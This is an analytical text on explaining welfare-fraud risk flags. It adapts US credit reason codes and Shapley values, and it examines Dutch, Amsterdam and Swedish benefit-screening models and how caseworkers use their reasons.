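Random selection has made it much simpler to explain why someone was chosen for a welfare check. If the city drew a woman's name by lot, an official can tell her so in one sentence, without having to explain anything about her life. The leaflet is less specific. It gives everyone the same two possible reasons, so each recipient has to ask which one applied to her.

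## Reason codes from credit scoring as a model for welfare flags

Random selection is easy to explain, but an agency that wants to keep scoring people needs another way to tell them why it picked them. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. They usually do this with reason codes, short standard statements such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy", which they can send without publishing their models.

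### What lenders must tell people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal credit opportunity (Regulation B)*. In 1976 Congress added race, national origin, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to explain refusals. Senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons. They also wanted refused applicants to learn something useful, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently.

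Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons to be specific and the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders must disclose the factors they actually scored, even one like "age of automobile" whose link to repayment may be unclear to the applicant. They do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a letter can give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

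The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a parallel duty on anyone who uses a credit score to turn a person down, including landlords, employers and insurers. They must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one was the number of recent credit inquiries, in order of their effect. The commentary treats the two duties as separate. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant earns too little, it does not meet its duty to explain the refusal by listing what lowered her credit score. Much the same distinction applies to welfare agencies, between the reason for selecting a case and the ground for deciding it.

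### The regulator's circulars and their withdrawal

Lenders that adopted machine learning could no longer always read the reasons for a decision off a scorecard. In May 2022, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* stated that they still had to give specific reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying it did not understand its own model, and it could not use a complex model that prevented it from giving accurate reasons. A footnote warned that lenders who explain a model after the fact by approximating it must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the models that are hardest to interpret.

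The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that explained decisions by ticking the closest reason on a standard form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because it affected future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

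Neither circular is in force in 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gave general reasons for the withdrawals. The bureau wanted to keep only guidance that reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back enforcement, and did not think anyone's reliance on the documents required it to keep them. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but a copy of its *Withdrawn Guidance* from June 2026 still lists both circulars.

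The act, the regulation and the commentary that the circulars quoted still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. The circulars were statements of policy and could not impose legal requirements of their own. Their withdrawal did remove a clear public warning that the regulator would apply the existing rules to complex models.

A separate rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, did amend Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one change could make those reasons less useful, because the CFPB no longer accepts that the act covers practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than others. A borrower who learns from a reason code that a lender penalised something closely linked to her national origin may find the penalty harder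 to challenge. In its summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading.

### Choosing the reasons on a scorecard

To choose reason codes, a lender has to compare the applicant with other applicants. The commentary says the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. It also accepts other methods that give similar results.

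Suppose a benefits agency did the same with a scorecard on which more points mean more risk. A single nurse on a low income claims for a nursery 14 kilometres from her home.

| Indicator | Her points | Average | Minimum | Above average | Above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low own contribution | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Distance to nursery | 22 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Being single | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
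| Total | 66 | 32 | 0 | 34 | 66 |

Her low own contribution adds more points to her score than anything else, so it is the main reason when points are measured from the minimum. But many claimants have a low own contribution and few use a nursery as far away as hers, so distance is the main reason when points are measured from the average. Both calculations are correct, although only the second shows what distinguishes her from other claimants.

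Even the commentary's two methods can rank the factors differently. If claims just below the cut-off average 22 points for own contribution, 16 for distance and 12 for being single, the nurse's points exceed those averages by 8, 6 and 2, and own contribution ranks first again.

If a model has only three indicators, a letter with room for four reasons would list them all, whichever method the agency used. The Dutch childcare model had 23, so the choice of method could have determined which ones a parent was told about. It is also hard to learn what lenders do in practice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) noted that it was unclear whether firms used the two methods in the commentary.

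They compared principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. For example, a lender might write that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Suppose the benefits agency checks every claim that scores at least 55 points. With a nursery at the average distance, the nurse would have scored 48 and avoided a check, but with an average own contribution she would have scored 56 and still been checked. If more caseworkers were free that month and the cut-off fell to 45, neither change alone would have been enough, so a counterfactual explanation of a flag can depend on staffing.

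### Shapley values for boosted trees

Subtraction works on a scorecard because each value of an indicator always earns the same points. In Rotterdam's boosted trees, the effect of one fact about a person depended on the others, so there were no fixed points to subtract. A common solution is Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's joint gains fairly among its members. Applied to a model, they assign each indicator a share of the difference between a person's score and a comparison score.

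Suppose a hypothetical model has only two indicators, a low own contribution and a distant nursery. A claimant with neither scores 0.10. A low contribution alone raises the score to 0.20, and a distant nursery alone leaves it at 0.10. Both together raise it to 0.60.

The Shapley value divides the nurse's extra 0.50 between distance and the own contribution by averaging what each adds over the two possible orders. If the own contribution goes into the calculation first, it adds 0.10, and distance then adds 0.40 by moving the score from 0.20 to 0.60. If distance goes in first, it adds nothing, and the own contribution then adds 0.50. The averages are 0.20 for distance and 0.30 for the own contribution, which add up to 0.50.

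For any number of indicators, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of indicator i, and n is the number of indicators. The sum runs over every set S of indicators that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of indicators in S. The term v(S) is the model's score using only the indicators in S, so the second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the n indicators in which the indicators in S, and no others, come before i.

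Rotterdam's model had 315 indicators, and the number of possible sets of those indicators has 95 digits. Nobody could calculate them one at a time, but software can use the structure of decision trees to get the same result much faster. The city could have used it to produce a ranked list for each recipient, with 315 contributions that added up to the difference between her score and the comparison score. An official could have read her the top four over the telephone, which was hardly possible with the model's 500 trees.

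A trained model usually needs a value for every indicator, so the method has to fill in missing ones. It can use the values of a single reference person or values drawn at random from other people, but random draws can produce impossible combinations, such as a childless parent. Drawing only from people who resemble the claimant avoids most of these combinations, but the method can then attribute part of the score to an indicator the model never used instead of one it did use, because the two are correlated.

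Shapley values also do not determine which comparison is right. On the nurse's scorecard, each value is her points for a factor minus the comparison points. Distance gets 18 and own contribution gets 10 if the comparison is the average, but they get 22 and 30 if it is the minimum.

They can also hide an interaction. In the invented tree used above to explain boosting, sharing a home raised the score by 0.05 for someone without money problems and lowered it by 0.05 for someone with them. Suppose a woman who has money problems and shares a home is compared with someone who has no money problems and lives alone. Sharing a home adds 0.05 if it is counted before money problems and subtracts 0.05 if it is counted after them, so its Shapley value is zero. A list of her main reasons would leave it out, although moving out would raise her score by 0.05.

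### How good are the reasons?

Different methods can produce different lists of reasons, and tests of which list is the most faithful, meaning the most accurate account of how the model behaved, also disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, sufficiency, measures how much of the score remains when the model is given only the stated reasons. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the model is given everything except the stated reasons.

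These two tests can conflict, as an invented example shows. A welfare model gives a claim a score of 0.90, and the agency can name either distance or own contribution as the reason. With distance alone the score would be 0.70, and with own contribution alone it would be 0.50, so distance is the better reason by the first test. But the claimant's postcode carries almost the same information as the distance, so removing distance lowers the score only to 0.85. Removing own contribution lowers it to 0.70, so own contribution is the better reason by the second test.

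Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can justify some choices of faithfulness test and rule out others. They applied this to a procedure that an American bank proposed for ranking possible sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution, measured from a fixed baseline. The law on refusal letters and the letters' purpose supported some of the bank's choices but left others open, so a lender that follows the rules carefully still has some discretion over what it tells people.

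That discretion troubled Barocas and colleagues more than the mathematics did. A lender can pick the reasons that suit it, and a borrower who sees only four cannot know what the lender left out. They recommended that lenders at least disclose how they choose the reasons.

### What codes could have told a caseworker

The works on credit discussed here do not propose a scheme for welfare, but two Dutch plans for welfare models had a similar aim. The Benefits Office designed its successor model so that caseworkers would know why it had selected a claim, and Rotterdam wanted a written note on how to explain individual scores before it used its new model. The codes in the following table are hypothetical and come from neither plan, but they use indicators from the old childcare benefits model.

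| Hypothetical code | What the caseworker could have checked |
|---|---|
| Many hours of care for the hours worked | Employment contract and payslips |
| No recorded parental link with the child | Whether the register is wrong, or the child is a foster child |
| Low own contribution | The income estimate and proof of payment |
| Distance to nursery | Whether the address is current and the child attends |
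| Moved house often | Nothing in particular |
| Not a Dutch national | Lawful residence, which the indicator did not measure |

The first four codes would have given a caseworker somewhere to start and let him ask for fewer documents, though they would not have required the office to do so. Asking for less could have mattered a good deal, because the office stopped many benefits after parents failed to send everything it wanted. A parent asked for two payslips has fewer chances to leave something out than one asked for a year of invoices, contracts and bank statements.

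Parents could also have used reason codes to correct mistakes, which is one purpose of the American letters. If the office had measured the distance to the nursery from an old address, a mother could have pointed this out, but she would have needed the indicator's value as well as its name. From "Distance to nursery: 41 km", she could see at once that something was wrong if the nursery was around the corner. American rules would allow a lender to leave out the value, so a welfare agency copying the system should be stricter and include it.

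Reason codes would also have given the Benefits Office a record it now lacks. If it had stored four codes with each flag, it could have looked up the main reasons years later, even without the old model. It would have had to protect the codes as personal data, but they would have given officials working on compensation better information than group averages.

### A code reading "not a Dutch national"

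The childcare model's use of nationality is the best argument for reason codes. Caseworkers could not have discovered this from a claim, but they would have learned of it from an accurate code on the work order.

Reason codes would also have made the office's denials much harder to sustain. A single work order or letter with the code "not a Dutch national" would have disproved what the tax administration told the data protection authority in 2017.

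Whether such a code would have appeared depends on how the office chose its reasons. On the Dutch scorecard of May 2018, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch claimants was apparently nine points. Suppose the nurse is not Dutch, the invented scorecard gives her nine extra points for this, and one claimant in nine gets the same addition, so the average is one point. If the office measures from the average, nationality contributes eight points and is her third reason, ahead of being single. If it measures from the minimum, nationality contributes nine points and is her fourth, behind being single. An office that listed three reasons could therefore have kept nationality out of her letter by measuring from the minimum, and all three listed reasons would still have been true.

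Barocas and colleagues worried about this discretion, which is more dangerous when the agency has something to hide. They also saw that counterfactual explanations, which usually look for the easiest change, could hide the influence of race or other characteristics that people cannot change. A letter advising the nurse to find a closer nursery could do this. The reasons she cannot do anything about are the most important to disclose if the aim is to expose discrimination.

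Vague wording could hide just as much. The age of the citizen number was the model's other indicator of who came from abroad. "Registration details" would have concealed the link to immigration that "citizen number issued three years ago" would have made fairly obvious. The withdrawn circular of 2023 was aimed at this kind of vagueness.

Publishing the list of indicators is a simpler and more reliable way than reason codes to find out whether a model uses nationality, because the list includes an indicator even if it never ranks among anyone's top four. But a parent can learn from reason codes that her nationality counted against her, and complain. Only a recalculated score could show whether she would have escaped the check if she had been Dutch.

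Reason codes also carry a risk. Caseworkers who read "not a Dutch national" might have treated it as a reason for suspicion, although some would have been alarmed that the model used it.

### A flag is not a refusal

American lenders must give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account or refusing to raise a credit limit. Examining an application more closely does not count. If a welfare agency copied this rule unchanged, people it checked and cleared would receive no explanation. They include the parents whose money arrived months late and Imane, whom Rotterdam investigated repeatedly without finding any wrongdoing.

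The credit rules contain a close parallel for people who do lose a benefit. Some lenders score an application with a model and then have a member of staff assess it. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the member of staff turns her down, the lender has to give only the staff member's reasons. But if her score falls in a "gray band", too low to approve and too high to reject, and the lender refuses her after a manual assessment, the CFPB commentary requires reasons from both stages.

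A flagged welfare claim resembles a credit application in the gray band, because the score sends it to a person who decides. By analogy, a parent whose benefit the office cut would be entitled to learn both what was wrong with her claim and why the model selected it. Under the Dutch practice, she could at best learn what was wrong with her claim.

The agency would have to decide when to tell her. A letter sent before the check could help someone who is cheating to prepare, which is a version of the argument that disclosure helps fraudsters. After the check this matters less, and the agency could write to everyone it had checked, including those it cleared. The letters could still reveal the model over time, since Barocas and colleagues note that people who can see enough explanations may be able to reconstruct a model.

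### Reasons that do not show an error

Reason codes show which factors affected a score, but not whether the claim is wrong. In the first hypothetical case, the nurse claimed 120 hours when the invoices showed 100, but the model flagged her for distance and low income, both of which she had reported correctly. If the caseworker had followed the codes and checked only her address and payslips, he would have missed the mistake. He had no codes and asked for the invoices, which was a better check.

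This would happen often if most indicators only described the kind of people whose past claims contained errors. Codes are more useful where an indicator is close to a legal test, as with the hours of care and the hours worked. An agency could leave out indicators that would give its caseworkers nothing to check, even if that made its predictions slightly worse.

This is less of a problem for lenders because they have more freedom to decide. Unless the factor is discriminatory or otherwise unlawful, a lender can refuse a loan because the applicant's car is old, and "age of automobile" is then the real and complete reason. A benefits agency must pay anyone who meets the legal conditions, and living far from a nursery is not a ground for refusal. If an agency reduced the nurse's benefit and gave "distance to nursery" as the reason, its notice would describe the model accurately but would not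 legally justify the reduction.

The educational purpose of the American letters transfers badly to welfare for similar reasons. A borrower may be able to pay off a credit card, but it would be absurd to suggest that a single mother find a partner to avoid a check. Even a sensible-looking change can backfire. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours applicants with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so the reason "length of employment" does not tell applicants whether more or less time in a job would help. "Length of relationship" would have been just as unhelpful to the invented mother in the tests of Rotterdam's model, because her score was highest when the relationship had lasted two years.

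### When indicators overlap

When two indicators measure nearly the same thing, the choice of which one to give as a reason is partly arbitrary. In the childcare model, a small parents' contribution was largely a sign of a low income, so training could have assigned most of the points to either indicator, or split them between the two, without changing the scores much.

Suppose the nurse's scorecard gives her 30 points for her own contribution and none for income, and after retraining it gives her 15 for each. Her life and her claim haven't changed, and her total is still 66. But her main reason, measured from the minimum, changes from her own contribution to distance, which has 22 points. The Benefits Office apparently retrained its model every quarter in 2016, so a parent flagged in March and again in June could have received different explanations of essentially the same result.

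A list of the top four reasons could have left out the most important one in Rotterdam, because the model split language into about 20 indicators. If each had added 0.01 to a recipient's score and her age had added 0.05, age would have topped her list, and the top four might not have included any language indicator. Together, though, the language indicators would have added 0.20, four times as much as age.

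Because Shapley values can be added together, the city could have combined the 20 language variables into one code, "command of Dutch". Grouping is probably the best available remedy, but someone has to decide what belongs in each group. For example, a caseworker's opinion that a person will take long to find a job could go under language, work or neither. In Rotterdam, people who had not passed the language requirement often received that opinion. An agency that did not want to admit how much language mattered could split the language code up again, so it should have to publish its groups along with its comparison.

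Codes would be worth even less with a tool like Nissewaard's, which could give different results for the same input.

### What codes could not have done for Robodebt

Robodebt did not use a score, so it had no factors to rank by their contribution to one. The closest equivalent to a reason code would have been a sentence such as "Your employer reported more income than you declared". For many recipients, this would have been true and would have explained why the department had written to them. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could have begun a review with the same sentence.

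A more detailed code, "income averaged over 26 fortnights", would have let the man who lost his job halfway through the year see why the department wanted A$2,275 from him. The code would have been specific and accurate and given the principal reason, which is all that Regulation B requires of a lender. The department would still have had no lawful basis for the debt, because an average could not show what he had earned in each fortnight.

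## Should the caseworker see the reasons?

An agency that can produce reasons for its flags still has to decide who sees them. The Benefits Office kept them from the caseworkers who used the old childcare model, then designed a successor that would show them. Amsterdam gave its reviewers a label. In Sweden, people with the highest scores went straight to investigators who dealt with suspected fraud.

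### What each side assumes

Suppose a model flags a tenant's housing benefit claim because she reported a rent of €740 a month and her landlord reported €610. A caseworker who knows this can call her, ask about the €130 difference and perhaps learn within minutes that she included her energy bill. He can also check whether the flag is based on an error, such as a landlord's figure that belongs to the flat next door. If she asks why he is calling, he can tell her. A caseworker who doesn't know the reason has to go through her lease, bank statements and household registration, and will probably ask her for all of them.

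The argument for hiding the reasons from caseworkers is that people who expect to find something wrong tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as confirmation. A caseworker who has seen a risk score of 0.93 may treat a transfer from the claimant's sister as undeclared income, though he would have let it pass in an ordinary file. If the agency records his correction as a success and trains the next model on it, that model learns from a finding that the first score helped produce.

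In an invented example, 30 of 100 flagged claims contain an error. A caseworker who has not seen the scores finds 24 of the errors and wrongly corrects 7 of the 70 sound claims. One who has seen the scores looks harder, finds 27 errors and wrongly corrects 14 sound claims. The caseworker who sees the scores therefore finds three more errors but makes seven more wrong corrections. That might be tolerable if a correction costs someone €20, but it was terrible under the old Dutch rules, when a correction could cost a family a whole year's childcare benefit.

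Blind review works only if the caseworker can't tell that a claim was flagged. At the Benefits Office, he knew the claim had been singled out, and this may have been enough to keep him looking. The usual remedy is to mix in claims drawn at random. If 30 percent of flagged claims and 10 percent of random ones contain an error, a claim from an evenly mixed pile has a 20 percent chance of containing one. With nine random claims for each flagged one, the chance falls to 12 percent, so being in the pile is only weak evidence of an error, but nine-tenths of the office's reviewing time then goes to claims the model did not select.

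The argument for withholding the reasons from caseworkers also assumes that a full examination does no harm. That may be true when an official quietly reads a file, but it is false when he suspends a payment or asks for a year of bank statements.

The argument for showing reasons holds only if the caseworker treats a reason as a question and has something to check. A caseworker can check "Your landlord reports a lower rent", but "Moved house often" leaves only a vague suspicion of a person who moves a lot. A score is worse because it conveys nothing but suspicion. The best arguments for disclosure concern facts that an official can verify, while the best arguments against it concern numbers and hints that an official can't, so much of the disagreement is easier to settle once scores and reasons are separated.

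### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with hypothetical decisions. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third group being civil servants. The experiments compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm did not have more influence than the expert in any of them.

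That is only partly reassuring, because someone who trusts an algorithm and a human expert equally, and trusts both too much, would show no automation bias on this test.

In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. The two researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as the scandal is forgotten. Selective adherence is a reason to be careful about showing caseworkers a code like "not a Dutch national", because they would see the stereotype along with the advice.

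*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 American experiment by Bansal and colleagues, tested whether explaining an AI system's answers helps the people using it. Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission questions with the system's help. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

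It is unclear how far this applies to benefits. In those tasks, the explanation supported an answer using material participants already had. A caseworker who learns that a tenant and landlord gave different figures has a new fact and can ring either of them to check it. The experiment is closer to showing the caseworker a list of model factors such as age, income and length of residence, which may sound convincing without providing anything to check.

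### The Dutch successor model

The Benefits Office began work on a replacement in 2020, first called *behandelkeuzemodel* (treatment choice model) and later IGB-Huur, a system for housing benefit only. The office decided not to reuse its old examples of correct and incorrect claims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), and wrote fixed rules instead. A claim that met at least one rule could go to a caseworker, and all rules had equal weight. One early rule picked out people who had changed their rent three times in quick succession, which might mean they did not know what to enter.

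With fixed rules, the caseworker would know which rule had selected the claim and would tell the claimant. Finding the reason takes no calculation, because it is the rule that the claim met.

In November 2021 the state secretary told parliament that the office had decided in September to run a small pilot on 500 applications. According to internal notes published with the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), the pilot actually ran from April to December 2021, and caseworkers handled only 150 applications.

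The office concluded that knowing the rule helped caseworkers explain clearly why a claim had been selected, and that both they and the claimants liked the openness. Claimants also valued being able to discuss their case by telephone, but these conversations took time. Because the office kept paying during the check, a longer check meant that anyone receiving too much had more to repay. If the overpayment was €150 a month, a check that took four months instead of one added €450 to the debt. The old procedure of withholding payment during the check had avoided this, but claimants went without the money in the meantime.

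These results are better evidence of whether people liked the approach than of whether it led to better decisions. With 150 cases and no comparison group of caseworkers who worked without the reasons, the pilot could not show that seeing the reasons reduced mistakes.

A May 2024 note to the state secretary explained why the office thought each rule might point to an error. Several of the explanations could lead a caseworker to opposite conclusions.

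| Rule | Innocent explanation in the note | Suspicious explanation in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts to enter the rent | The claimant is unsure of the right figure | The claimant is testing which rent brings in more |
| Rent at or just under the legal maximum | The claimant thinks the maximum is the figure to enter | The claimant chose the figure to stay eligible |
| Rent first above the maximum, then below it | The earlier figure was wrong | The claimant changed the figure to get the benefit |
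| Rent briefly below the maximum, then above it | None | The claimant first gave a low figure to secure a lasting right |
| Maximum service costs in every category | The claimant entered the permitted maximum by mistake | None |

A work order that reads "rent at the maximum: ask what it includes" would prompt a different phone call from one that reads "rent at the maximum: possible manipulation", although both would accurately describe why the rule exists. The risk of confirmation bias therefore depends partly on how the agency words its reasons, and the agency can change that wording much more easily than it can change how caseworkers think.

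### The second pilot and what the caseworkers could not have noticed

Before a second pilot, officials discussed letting caseworkers review the selected claims without changing anyone's benefit. This would have protected people if the selection later proved discriminatory. The Ministerie van Financiën saw three drawbacks: the office would ask people for documents and then do nothing with them, it would knowingly leave some benefits too high, and the pilot would not test the whole process, including what happened when claimants objected. The ministry chose to run the full process, including repayments, with an evaluation halfway through.

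Over seven months the office selected 2,400 claims, two-thirds by the rules and one-third at random. By September 2024 the interim evaluation had found that the rules selected disproportionate numbers of younger people, single people without children, people whose rent was high for their income and people without Dutch nationality. People without Dutch nationality made up 14 percent of housing benefit recipients and 24 percent of those selected by the rules.

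No rule mentioned nationality. A caseworker would have seen a sensible reason in every file, such as a disagreement with the landlord about the rent, and could have handled a hundred files without noticing the pattern. The old model used nationality as an indicator, so showing caseworkers its reasons would have exposed that. In this case, the office found the difference by comparing groups, which it would have had to do whether or not caseworkers saw the reasons.

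The evaluation did not yet show whether the over-representation had a legitimate cause. Management let the pilot continue but postponed the final award for all 2,400 people so it could still undo corrections if the selection proved unlawful.

By May 2025 the office had cut its indicators from nine to two. The first applied to people who seemed to own the home they claimed to rent, since owners are not entitled to housing benefit. The second applied when someone related to the claimant lived at the same address but was missing from the application. The state secretary, Palmen (2025), told parliament that the office would start using this version on 1 June. Two more indicators awaited analysis. The office dropped the others because it could not establish that they worked or because coming changes to the benefit had made them pointless.

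Both surviving reasons give a caseworker an obvious first question. For example, asking "Do you own this flat?" could reveal that the claimant made a mistake or that the property record is out of date.

In the test behind the choice, the office called an indicator effective if the claims it selected led to a changed payment more often than random claims did. If caseworkers knew the reason for each selected claim, they also knew which claims were random, and they may have searched the two groups differently, for example by looking harder at the rent when that was the reason given. The notes describe no attempt to hide which claims were random. This matters little for ownership, which is either true or false, but it could have made an indicator that called for more judgement look more effective than it was. So an agency that favours informed review in daily work still has a good reason to use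 blind review when it tests a model.

The office planned to keep selecting some claims at random after June 2025 to monitor the rules. These claims give it a continuing comparison, but the same problem will affect that comparison unless caseworkers first assess each file without knowing how the claim was chosen.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to use a predictive model that people could understand. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, screened new welfare applications. It was meant to decide, in place of caseworkers, which applications to send to the investigations department, and to find more errors while sending fewer applications.

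The model was an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each indicator and adds up the results, so an analyst can see how much the number of registered addresses, for example, contributed to one person's score. It is nearly as easy to read as a scorecard. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) found that models of this type performed nearly as well as the best black-box models on Swiss data about long-term unemployment. The task was different, but the result suggests that an agency may not have to give up much accuracy to get a model people can read.

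Smart Check used 15 indicators, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The reviewer received a label, "investigation-worthy" or not. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave advice, and a third, from the income department, made the decision. The city wrote work instructions to discourage too much trust in the label and trained staff to use it. The entry also states that the algorithm made clear which data had led to the label, but it does not describe what appeared on the employee's screen. The reasons were therefore available in principle, but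 the employee making the first check may not have read them.

### How far a reviewer could have trusted the label

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for how often the original model's label was wrong.

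| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A reviewer who saw only flagged files would have found that the fl
 was right more often for non-Dutch applicants, and might have learned to trust it more for them. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. The reviewer could not have seen this, because most of the people needed for the comparison were not flagged.

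The city reduced this bias by giving some training cases more weight and others less. In internal tests the model also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. It then processed nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the original pattern.

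Accounts differ on what role people played in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The human in the first account may be the enforcement employee who checked the label. If he saw the label before judging the application, automation bias would have led him to agree with some wrong flags, making the model look better than it was. Even so, its results looked poor enough to end the pilot. Reviewers who had seen the label also rejected many of the model's flags, so they did not simply approve whatever it flagged.

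Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers. The city had also tested their judgement and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. This complicates the case for blind review, which removes the model's influence but not the reviewer's own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

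Smart Check's readable design let journalists construct a hypothetical applicant and see how the model would score her. But the city could not tell from reading the model whether its scores were fair or useful, and an official could have accurately explained a flag that an applicant should never have received. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that included benefit recipients, objected on broader grounds. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

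### Sweden: a score that chose the investigator

From at least 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) used machine learning to choose which claims to check. One of its models scored parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child.

In the agency's ordinary checks, caseworkers allowed for the possibility that a person had made a mistake. The "control" department handled cases of suspected criminal intent, and its investigators could search through a person's social media accounts. Amnesty International reports that the people with the highest scores went to this department automatically.

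This was the worst kind of informed review, because the investigator knew the case was under suspicion but may not have known a single indicator behind it. The agency refused to disclose the indicators to outsiders, and it is unclear what it told its own staff. Hiding the risk score from him would have changed nothing, since he knew the case had come to his department, which dealt with suspected fraud.

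The model had no basis for that suspicion. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 1,047 were selected at random and 5,082 by the model. The data recorded whether a claim contained a mistake, but not whether the mistake was deliberate. In its national fraud estimates, the agency counted a claim as fraud if two or more days were wrong, though nobody had examined the parent's intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the incorrect claims counted as fraud. With a limit of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent.

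In 2022 the department investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this allowance and reported 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors gave the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. The figures may not cover exactly the same people at each stage, and some real fraud cannot be proved. Even so, an investigator who assumed intent would probably have been unable to prove it in most cases.

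Among people who had made no mistake, the model was about 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men, and 2.4 times as likely to flag people with a foreign background as people with a Swedish background. The agency told Lighthouse Reports that wrongful selection was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. That argument does not hold when the agency has in effect told the investigator to expect a fraudster, though it might if the investigator started with an open mind and the inquiries did not burden the parent.

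The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an analysis by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in a model that vetted claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department similarly stressed that a person always made the final decision. That leaves open what the person knows about the selection, and so whether they assess the claim independently or just follow the model.

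The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025 into how the agency selected parents for checks. IMY has since closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). Computer Weekly reported that the agency had discontinued the model.

### Judging first and reading the reason afterwards

An agency could combine the two positions in a single check. A caseworker would first read the file without knowing why it was flagged and record what, if anything, seemed wrong. The system would then show him the reason. He could change his assessment, but would have to note which fact led him to do so.

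Some experimental evidence supports this order. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, including having them decide first. In an experiment with 199 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these methods than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Caseworkers with a backlog might feel the same, and an agency should expect some to enter an arbitrary answer in the first box to reach the second.

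The two-stage record would also show whether the reasons helped. Suppose caseworkers handle 1,000 claims, find a fault in 250 at the first stage, and find one in another 60 after reading the reason. If independent reviewers later uphold 50 of those 60 findings, the reasons are pointing caseworkers to real errors, but if they uphold only 20, the reasons are mostly creating unfounded suspicion. The Benefits Office could not have made this comparison under its old model, because caseworkers never saw a reason, or in its first pilot, because they saw it from the start.

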